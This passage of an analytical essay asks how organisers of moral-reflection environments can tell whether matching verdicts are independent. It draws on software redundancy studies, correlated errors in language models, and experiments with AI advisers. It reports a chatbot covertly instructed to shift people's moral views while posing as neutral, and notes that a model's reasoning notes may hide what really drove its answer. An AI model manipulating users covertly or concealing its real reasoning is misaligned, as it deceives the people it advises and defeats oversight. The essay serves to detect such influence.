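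Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been run on several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently.

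The prediction works as follows. Let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of program *i*. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₂₇*).

The probability that exactly one fails, *P₁*, is the sum of *P₀pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) over all the programs. The probability that two or more fail is whatever remains, *P* = 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. In *n* tests, we would expect *nP* shared failures, which here is about 126. If *K* is the number observed, then

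*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

With independent failures, *z* would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time. It was 100.5.

Programs written far apart still failed on the same tests. One Virginian program failed on 323 tests, and one Californian program failed on all of them. Given how rarely each program failed, we would expect fewer than one shared failure if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

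Nobody could have found this by comparing the students' programs only with each other. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed, so any mistake the versions shared could have counted as correct. Organisers who compare moral verdicts can also only check them against each other, because they have no separately tested answer.

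### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics thought that students working casually had produced poor programs, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. NASA later led a similar study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, that study also found that the programs didn't fail independently.

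The critics also cited their own study of six programs, in which they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. This does not show that the programs failed independently, because it counts mistakes in the code rather than failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found that different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same test. The critics did not test whether this happened in their six programs.

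Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that programs failing together will mislead a voting system only if they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson respond that a program has also failed if it gives no answer when one is required. Otherwise, a program that aborted every time would count as reliable. They are right about software, but Joseph's point applies to moral verdicts. If participants in one flawed environment wrongly condemn fish farming and participants in another wrongly praise it, nobody will mistake their verdicts for agreement. However, each program had 241 outputs to get wrong, while a moral question may have only two or three possible verdicts, so participants in different flawed environments will often agree by chance.

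Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this program, engineers who assumed that separate versions fail independently would overestimate the reliability of the combined system. They did not claim that separate versions are useless.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Programmers bring similar training to a problem. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed this mistake on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Professional experience did not prevent shared failures either, as a programmer with more than ten years of experience had failures that coincided with those of a student with none.

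Teams also work from the same specification, and if it is unclear, they may all misread it in the same way. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment and didn't think it had caused the shared faults they examined. Researchers who later reused it found an ambiguity in how it described angles, so even careful authors can miss problems in their own instructions.

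Some parts of a problem are harder than others. The programmers gave very similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form and seeing whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs, perhaps because ordinary testing removes unusual individual mistakes more easily than mistakes that also seem natural to the testers.

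Each of these causes has a counterpart in protected environments.

| What the teams share | In the software experiment | In protected environments |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and training | Similar courses in mathematics and computing | A society in which hardly anyone questions eating fish |
| Instructions | One specification | A funder's brief that asks about animal welfare but never about pollution |
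| Reference material | Possibly the same textbooks | A reading list copied from an earlier environment |
| Recruitment pool | Advanced computing students | Volunteers who can spare a month |
| Tools | A supplied function for comparing numbers | One AI model that summarises the evidence for every group |
| The problem itself | Easily forgotten cases in geometry | The difficulty of imagining what a fish feels, if it feels anything |

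The last row would still apply even if the teams shared nothing else. Before each team starts, organisers could ask which parts of the moral question it expects to find hardest. If every team names the same part, agreement on that part deserves less trust.

### Language models from different companies

Teams that share no staff or materials may still use AI tools, and buying those tools from different companies may not be enough to keep the teams independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by examining multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If the models erred independently and were equally likely to choose each wrong option, they would often choose different ones.

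| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

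Random choice is too low a baseline for judging the overlap in errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably choose many of the same ones. This makes it harder to tell how much of the overlap comes from the way companies build models. Whatever its cause, the overlap is a problem for an organiser who wants independent tools. These models are old now, but the better ones shared more errors, so it would be optimistic to expect newer ones to be more independent.

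*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages were used to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. On a million new tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently (*z* = 29.2). The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 possible pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different coding tools.

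Most of the trouble came from one geometry problem. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote can overrule one bad program, but not if a second program in the group makes the same mistake.

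Open-ended writing is closer to what an AI tool would do in a protected setting. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as identical. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

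Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to one request will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones. Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. This is a serious flaw in the original comparison, but it doesn't explain all of the similarity. Pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and when 43 of the original models wrote about time, 90% of their answers compared it to a river.

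People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to other creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

On moral questions, the models' reasons seem less varied than their conclusions suggest. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same moral label 91% of the time, only slightly more often than human annotators (88%), but gave different reasons from people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten values that models mentioned most made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.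 If every environment uses AI to draft its arguments about fish farming, participants may hear a lot about consumer choice whichever company supplies the model.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several features of the industry that could explain the overlap: shared text from the web, similar designs and training goals, and overlapping methods of adjusting models after their initial training. Choosing a model trained in more languages may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that the tested models portrayed the world's moral views as more uniform and generally more liberal than surveys do, and that the multilingual models were not clearly better. Mixing models is still worth trying, because *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that a panel of models matched the spread of human judgments more closely than any single model did.

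### How much five matching verdicts are worth

Suppose reflection in each of five environments can produce one of four verdicts: fish farming is permissible, permissible if farmers stun the fish before slaughter, permissible only for some species, or wrong. In all five, the verdict is that it is wrong. A defender says that the participants had a settled view, which any reasonable environment would have revealed. A sceptic says that the environments' designs determined the verdicts.

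If the sceptic is right and each design leads to one of the four verdicts independently and with equal probability, each of the other four environments has a one-in-four chance of matching the first. All five will agree with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. On the defender's view, agreement was certain. Agreement is therefore 256 times more probable on the defender's view than on the sceptic's (a likelihood ratio of 256). Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now be 99.6% confident in the defender's.

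Now allow a 20% chance that some shared cause, such as a common reading list, fixes all five verdicts. On the sceptic's view, the probability of agreement becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 1/256 ≈ 0.203.

The likelihood ratio falls to 4.9, so the same person should be only 83% confident. The defender's position may be even weaker, because a settled view won't always survive a month of discussion. If it produced full agreement only 60% of the time, the ratio would be about 3.

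More environments of the same kind hardly help. The table gives the likelihood ratio when every environment agrees and the defender's view guarantees agreement.

| Chance of a shared cause | 2 environments | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 256 | 262,144 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 14 | 72 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 19 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

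If *q* is the chance of a shared cause, the ratio can never exceed 1/*q*. Agreement among three environments with a 5% chance of a shared cause is therefore better evidence than agreement among ten with a 20% chance. A few runs could not establish that the chance is tiny. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for programs that must almost never fail, no practical experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

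These figures assume that nobody knows which verdict the shared cause would favour, but often people do know. Suppose an animal charity paid for all five environments, and any influence it had would be towards condemning fish farming. On the sceptic's view, unanimous condemnation then has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.201. On the defender's view, it has a probability of 1/4 if the defender had no idea beforehand which settled view people would have. The ratio is only 1.2, so the agreement is almost worthless as evidence. But if all five environments had found fish farming permissible, the charity's influence couldn't explain it, and the ratio would be 320.

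### Which differences matter

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it holds up under different methods or assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He argued that all models simplify, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

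William Wimsatt developed this into a general account in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) and warned that robustness can be an illusion. For years, models of evolution had all implied that selection between groups of animals was too weak to matter much. Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak. Their agreement had seemed impressive because the models differed in many other ways.

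Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober were more sceptical in a 1993 paper on Levins. If we know that at least one of several models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all of them could be false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence that they are right, since it may only reflect something they have in common. This is a serious problem for a realist who hopes that several environments have found the moral truth, because every environment could be bad. It is less of a problem for someone asking only about design influence. If the verdict stays the same when the schedule changes, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on the schedule, whether or not any of the groups is right.

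Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) explains which differences between methods are useful. A new method adds evidence when it would probably give the same result if the favoured explanation were true, but a different result if a particular rival were true. In the nineteenth century, Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water and wondered whether they were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen wouldn't have settled the question. He tried powdered glass and rock. These jiggled too, which ruled out life as the explanation.

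If five environments all showed a film of dying fish, a critic who thinks the film produced the verdict would have expected them all to agree, even if they were held in different cities with different furniture and food. Adding one environment without the film would test the critic's explanation better than adding several more with it.

### A rule for choosing differences

Knight and Leveson doubted that programmers working separately would produce enough variety by chance. They noted that makers of safety-critical hardware look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design. Organisers of protected settings can similarly vary the shared feature most likely to have produced the agreement, as long as the alternative is also reasonable.

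To apply this rule, they would first ask critics to list everything the environments share, estimate how likely each item is to determine the verdict, and say which verdict it would favour. Suppose the critics split the 20% chance of a shared cause among three items, at most one of which could have determined the verdict: 12% for the reading list, 5% for the AI model and 3% for the recruitment agency.

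| Change | Likelihood ratio if all agree |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 |
| Five more environments of the same kind | 5.0 |
| A different AI model in each environment | 6.5 |
| A different reading list in one environment | 8.8 |
| A different reading list in each environment | 12 |
| Different reading lists and AI models in each environment | 30 |

The calculation assumes that a change completely removes the shared cause. A new reading list compiled from the same three review articles wouldn't do that, and an AI model from another company might not either. Instructions to be different may also achieve less than they seem to. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unusual metaphors, the answers became more varied by several measures and the most common idea appeared less often, but the researchers couldn't show that the number of distinct ideas had increased.

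The critics' percentages are guesses, but organisers can partly check them by including factual questions with known answers, as suggested earlier, and counting shared mistakes. Suppose each of five environments answers 40 such questions and gets 10% of them wrong. If their errors were independent, two or more environments would be wrong together on about three questions, so nine would be a warning that the errors are related. The count alone wouldn't identify the cause, since environments may also miss the same questions because those questions are hard, but an identical and peculiar wrong answer might be traced to a particular article or AI summary. Even if the environments shared few factual mistakes, organisers would learn little about whether their errors on questions of value are independent.

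Organisers should make these choices before they see any verdict, to avoid what Yudkowsky called gerrymandering. They should also publish a list of the features they didn't vary. Agreement among five environments in one country, for example, can't show that the verdict is independent of that country's culture.

### Teams with opposed moral views

A list of suspected influences will be incomplete, because critics can name only the ones they notice. Having people who disagree about the moral question each design the setting can vary many features at once, including some that nobody has listed. Opponents and defenders of fish farming will probably choose different experts, examples and facilitators without being told to.

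Suppose the sceptic is right that design decides the verdict, and each team's environment has a 70% chance of producing the verdict its team favours. If two teams both oppose fish farming, the probability that both environments condemn it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one team opposes it and the other defends it, the probability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With four teams that all oppose it, the probability that all four environments condemn it is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. By this measure, agreement between one opposed pair is slightly better evidence against the sceptic than agreement among four teams on the same side.

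The advantage depends on each team's views influencing its design. Campaigners anxious to look fair might give fish farmers extra time, and their environment would then lean less towards condemnation than the calculation assumes, or even lean the other way. Teams could also try to win, in which case two different verdicts might show only that both teams are good at steering people who would have agreed under ordinary conditions. This is another reason to have people with opposed views approve each environment before it opens.

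If the teams still get different verdicts, they can look for the cause by swapping parts of their designs. Some new groups could follow the campaigners' schedule with the fish farmers' reading list, and others the fish farmers' schedule with the campaigners' list. If the verdict changes with the reading list under both schedules, the two sides can look for the articles responsible and argue about whether those articles belong on the list.

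Opposed teams can still overlook the same things. A campaigner and a fish farmer may both assume that the only question is how much the fish suffer, and both may fail to invite anyone who fishes for a living in waters that the farms pollute. A third team should come from outside their dispute. To find it, the organisers could ask people who care about neither side's argument what both sides have left out.

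## AI advisers inside the environment

An AI adviser takes part in the reflection. It talks to each participant alone, so nobody else hears what it raised or left out, and one instruction can change all of those conversations. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions can therefore influence the verdict, even if they introduce the adviser as neutral. Teams that disagree about fish farming may still give their participants the same sort of adviser, because they think of it as a tool.

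### A coach with hidden instructions

In April 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong described an experiment with a chatbot whose instructions called it an ethics coach "with neutral position" but also told it to shift people's moral judgments without revealing the direction. According to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. They discussed the act itself for four of the acts and, as a control, made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

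The chatbot pushed for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These are large changes for five minutes of conversation, but the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. A balanced discussion might also have made extreme ratings at both ends more moderate, and the small talk can't rule this out because it wasn't about the act. The researchers could have tested this by having the chatbot push some people's high ratings even higher.

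The evidence that the changes lasted is weaker. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people repeat them, because some were extreme by chance. The researchers checked for this drift and found none over the five minutes. But over the following two weeks, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell too, which narrowed the gap between them and the ratings the chatbot had lowered. The researchers also suggest that the effects grew over time, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

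The researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Designers who want to know whether participants noticed should ask them.

### A conversation with no target

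An AI adviser may shift people's views even if nobody tells it which way to push them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a different city from their partner. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their own values after each.

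Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The instructions described a thinking partner that would never recommend a decision and named no values. The other 50 read a fixed text that the researchers had combined from the three models' responses. They saw it in the same window, under the same "Thinking partner" label, but couldn't reply.

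This control group makes the experiment unusually informative. Let *C* be the average score of the people who conversed and *R* the average score of those who only read, with numbers for the rounds. The effect of conversation is then

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*R*₂ − *R*₁).

The subtraction removes the effects of everything the groups shared: the dilemmas, the writing, the questionnaire, the AI label and reading AI-written text. If the control group had seen no AI-written text, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of conversing with an AI from the effect of reading what it wrote.

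The score compares personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People who conversed moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values relative to the readers (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). They mostly did so by giving more weight to their own success, and their concern for others hardly fell. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

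The comparison tests the effect of conversation as a whole, so it can't show which part of it mattered. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and they could raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text only restated what was already in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed any decisions.

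If such shifts do affect decisions, even a short-lived one could determine the verdict when participants vote right after talking to the adviser. Designers could hold the vote after a day without AI. Better still, they could randomly assign half the groups to vote immediately and half to wait, to see whether the delay changes the result.

### When people resist

People don't accept everything an AI recommends. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested British participants on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

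In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people advice on a dilemma that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. They told some participants that ChatGPT had written the advice and others that a philosopher had. The advice moved answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no detectable difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. In a second experiment, 490 people first saw an AI adviser handle other problems either well or absurdly. The absurd version might, for example, recommend daily interpretive dance in response to a question about lazy teammates. Participants who saw the absurd version trusted the adviser less, but its later advice on the dilemma moved them about as much as it moved the other participants.

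The third experiment advised all 663 participants to take the selfish option but varied the reasons given. Some read sensible arguments for it, and others read the bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The two versions were about equally persuasive. A third group read the argument that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply, and moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. They note that Krügel and colleagues, working independently on a life-and-death dilemma, also found that adding a justification made no difference.

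Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas like the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Others first heard answers that went against common moral views, either from six actors on a video call, from a supposed AI (recordings in a robotic voice), or from the same supposed AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification added. People largely resisted the AI's answers when it gave no justification. When it did, they conformed about as much as those who heard the actors, though with around 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

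The disagreement may come from differences in the questions. Advice to sell a laptop for more money seems harmless even without reasons, but advice about who should die needs an explanation when it goes against the listener's own moral sense. Either way, people seem to resist advice that looks obviously wrong. This protects them better from a broken adviser than from a competent but biased one, which will rarely say anything absurd.

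Participants also wrote down each answer privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues think the people who listened to the AI had changed their minds, while many of those who listened to the actors were only being polite. That is plausible, but participants wrote their answers moments after hearing the AI, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Their explanation also means that private ballots, a good safeguard against social pressure, may not protect a verdict from an AI adviser. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons told an interviewer that "the authorship was mine".

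### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also mediate between participants instead of advising them one at a time. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a social or political question.
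2. One language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how far each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose among them.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it in light of their opinions and criticisms.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. About 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to end less divided than they began. The round of criticism raised approval further.

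To test for bias, Tessler and colleagues examined whose views the statements reflected. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper from the project, reports that the machine had weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers before the criticisms, but had given the minority too much weight afterwards. If four members condemn fish farming and one defends it, the final statement might therefore be milder than the group's opinions warrant.

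This was a sensible test of whether the machine treated members equally. But like the polarization measures in the Deliberative Polls, it would not detect a slant that affected every group alike, such as wording that always made suffering sound more important than jobs.

High approval isn't much reassurance either. The second model is meant to find statements that people will endorse, so their approval mostly shows that the selection worked.

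### Critics and successors

Follow-up work published in 2025 and 2026 seems to include more criticism and new systems than repeat trials by other teams. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several objections. Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the target, the training data and the way of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepted the statistics but argued that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

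Palomo Hernández's point is the most practical one for a protected environment. A mediator that looks for common ground will tend to steer a divided group towards something like compulsory stunning for farmed fish, while one built to sharpen the disagreement might leave the same group with two clear positions. Either could be a reasonable design. The developers can reply that the process helps groups that need a joint decision, and they stress its speed, fairness and ability to serve many people more than its superiority to human mediators. This is a good defence for a town council that must agree on a budget, but it is less persuasive for a moral verdict, where the participants might do better to stay divided.

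Pol.is, an older tool, has people vote on each other's statements and groups them by their voting patterns, so it displays disagreement instead of resolving it. Fish and colleagues (2025) worked out how to choose a set of statements that represents different opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the most, using AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It reports that existing mediators still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it aims to save them that effort. But in a protected environment that effort is the reflection, so a conclusion reached without it would belong to the AI representatives.

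### Swapping the model

Organisers can test an AI adviser in ways they can't test a person. The simplest is to swap in another model and keep the instructions and everything else the same. If participants reach the same verdict with either model, the verdict probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one of them. But models from different companies share many tendencies, so a shared slant could also produce the same verdict.

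In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, someone who compared only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would have found no significant difference and might have declared them all neutral. Comparison with a group that read a fixed text showed that all three had moved people in the same direction. The comparison between models was also too weak to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.37 points, roughly the size of the whole effect of conversing.

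A difference between models wouldn't show which one to trust. It could arise because one model writes longer replies (the median first reply was 191 words for Claude and 87 for Gemini) or gives better information about fish.

### Reversing the instructions

Organisers can also test the adviser's influence by telling it to argue against fish farming in some test groups and to defend it in others. If the groups reach the same verdict, organisers should first read the transcripts, because the adviser may not have followed its instructions. If it did, the participants are probably not easily swayed by this adviser's open arguments on this question. Subtler influences, such as which considerations the adviser mentions first, could still affect them.

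If the verdicts differ, participants can be steered, but that doesn't show that the real adviser steers them. To find out, organisers need to compare a group that has the real adviser with a group that has none.

| Adviser | Participants who condemn fish farming |
|---|---|
| Told to argue against it | 70% |
| Told to defend it | 50% |
| Told to be neutral | 66% |
| None | 60% |

The slanted advisers can clearly sway people, and the neutral one may lean towards condemnation, but the smaller effect takes far more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap, the organisers need about 90 people with each adviser. For the 6-point gap, they need about 1,000. A team with 100 people in each group could show that a slanted adviser sways people and then wrongly conclude that the neutral one has no slant.

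### Comparing it with a human or with nothing

If participants reach the same verdict with an AI mediator as with a human facilitator, organisers have some reason to think the AI adds no influence beyond what a person would. But the person may be steering them too, as some of Spada and Vreeland's classroom moderators did. Matching verdicts would also be likely if the facilitator had learned the job from the same handbook that shaped the AI's instructions.

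In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during online political arguments, and people could accept, edit or ignore its suggestions. The assistant improved the conversations and made people more willing to let opponents speak, but it didn't change their positions on policy. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can help people talk without moving their opinions, though an adviser that supplies arguments, rather than help with wording, could have a different effect.

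An unchanged average can also hide changes that cancel out. In the Hong Kong study, ratings rose by about 1.25 points when the chatbot pushed for strictness and fell by about 0.5 when it pushed for leniency. If a chatbot pushed two people who started low towards strictness and five who started high towards leniency, changes of these sizes would leave the group's average almost exactly the same, even though all seven people had moved. Organisers should therefore record each participant's view before and after, and look at the individual changes as well as the average.

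### Rerunning it on recorded discussions

Organisers can test an AI mediator for bias by giving it the same recorded opinions a thousand times, which they cannot do with a human facilitator, who would remember the earlier meetings. They can shuffle the order of the opinions, change the speakers' names, or swap the sizes of the two sides, so that four critics of fish farming and one defender become one critic and four defenders. If the mediator is even-handed, the statement it writes for the group should reflect the new numbers and not depend on the names. Reruns need no new participants, so organisers can do enough of them to detect small biases. They could start with the data from the Habermas Machine experiments, which its developers have made public.

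As with whole environments, they first need repeated runs on identical input to see how much the results vary by chance.

A null result shows that the mediator's text doesn't depend on the changed features. It doesn't show how people would react to that text, and it can't reveal a slant present in every run. Recordings also stop being a fair basis for reruns once participants have responded to AI output. Members of a Habermas Machine group write their opinions before they see any AI output, so organisers can fairly rerun the first draft. But members then criticise that particular draft, and they would have written different criticisms of another one. Conversations with an adviser have this problem from the second message onwards. Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice echoed the words and ideas of their own conversation more than those of another participant's conversation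 with the same model about the same dilemma. A different early reply could therefore have led them to write different advice.

Reruns partly address the problem Christiano raised, that only a manipulator sees the remarks he chose not to send. Investigators can have the adviser generate a hundred alternative replies to the same message and compare them with the one the participant received. If the adviser drafts several replies and a second program picks one, the organisers should save all the drafts. Investigators could then easily spot a program that regularly picks the draft most hostile to fish farming, even if every reply it picked was reasonable.

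### Why reading the adviser's reasoning is not enough

Organisers should read the adviser's instructions and what it wrote, since they might find an instruction to persuade or a false claim. The Hong Kong chatbot would have failed this check at once if anyone had seen its instructions. But reading cannot replace these experiments, because the instructions that Rahman and colleagues used look harmless, and people's views still shifted.

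Checking an adviser's arguments also assumes that the arguments are what persuade people. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, adding sensible reasons to a recommendation did not detectably increase its influence. An inspector who checked only the reasons would have missed the effect of the recommendation itself.

The same values can also support opposite recommendations. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues built three AI advisers for each of 121 participants from a questionnaire about that person's values. One reasoned from the values the participant ranked higher but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. For example, it told someone who puts family first to take a promotion, because the money would help the children. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose this one 40% of the time, more often than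 either of the others. They may have wanted a challenge based on their own concerns, which is a healthy wish. But a slanted adviser could use the same method to argue from each participant's own values to the designers' verdict every time, and no single transcript would look suspicious.

Many models write working notes before they reply, and investigators could read those too. The notes reveal more than the reply if they record what produced it, but a model can write a plausible justification that leaves out the real influence on its answer, much as people in the swapped-survey experiment defended views they had never expressed. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model reports reduced monitorability, which roughly means that observers are less able to tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing. Finding a plan to steer participants in the notes is strong evidence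 of steering, but finding none is only weak evidence that there is no such plan, and that evidence becomes weaker as monitorability falls.

### Why simulated participants cannot replace people

Since human participants are expensive, organisers may want to test the adviser on simulated ones. A language model can play a fish farmer or a vegetarian, and a thousand such conversations cost little. These tests are good for finding obvious faults and choosing which designs to try on people, but they can't provide the final check.

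Simulated participants may miss faults that real ones would expose, partly because models vary less than people. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a model's replies to different participants about the same dilemma had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means identical in meaning. The participants' own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56. Those models were acting as advisers, and instructing them to play different characters would probably make their replies more varied. But a participant who asks a question nobody planned for is the most likely to expose a fault and the hardest to simulate.

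A simulated participant may also share the adviser's blind spots. If both tend to discuss suffering and omit pollution, neither will detect the omission. A simulated participant also has no neighbours to face afterwards. The people who agreed aloud with six actors and then wrote down something else were afraid of being judged, whereas a model that imitates them is repeating what people have done in other settings.

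Organisers can check that a simulation predicts how real people respond, but only for questions and environments in which they already have results from real people. For a new moral question with a new adviser, they would need human results to know whether the simulation still works, and collecting those results would already be the check that the simulation was meant to provide. Past success is a reason to let simulations narrow the choice, for instance from fifty sets of instructions to four. The organisers should then test those four on people, including some who dislike talking to machines. When Park and colleagues asked participants to imagine using the advisers for new tasks, participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices where the adviser would act on its own. People who would refuse an adviser are easy to leave out of a simulation, and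 their verdicts would help to show how the adviser affects everyone else.
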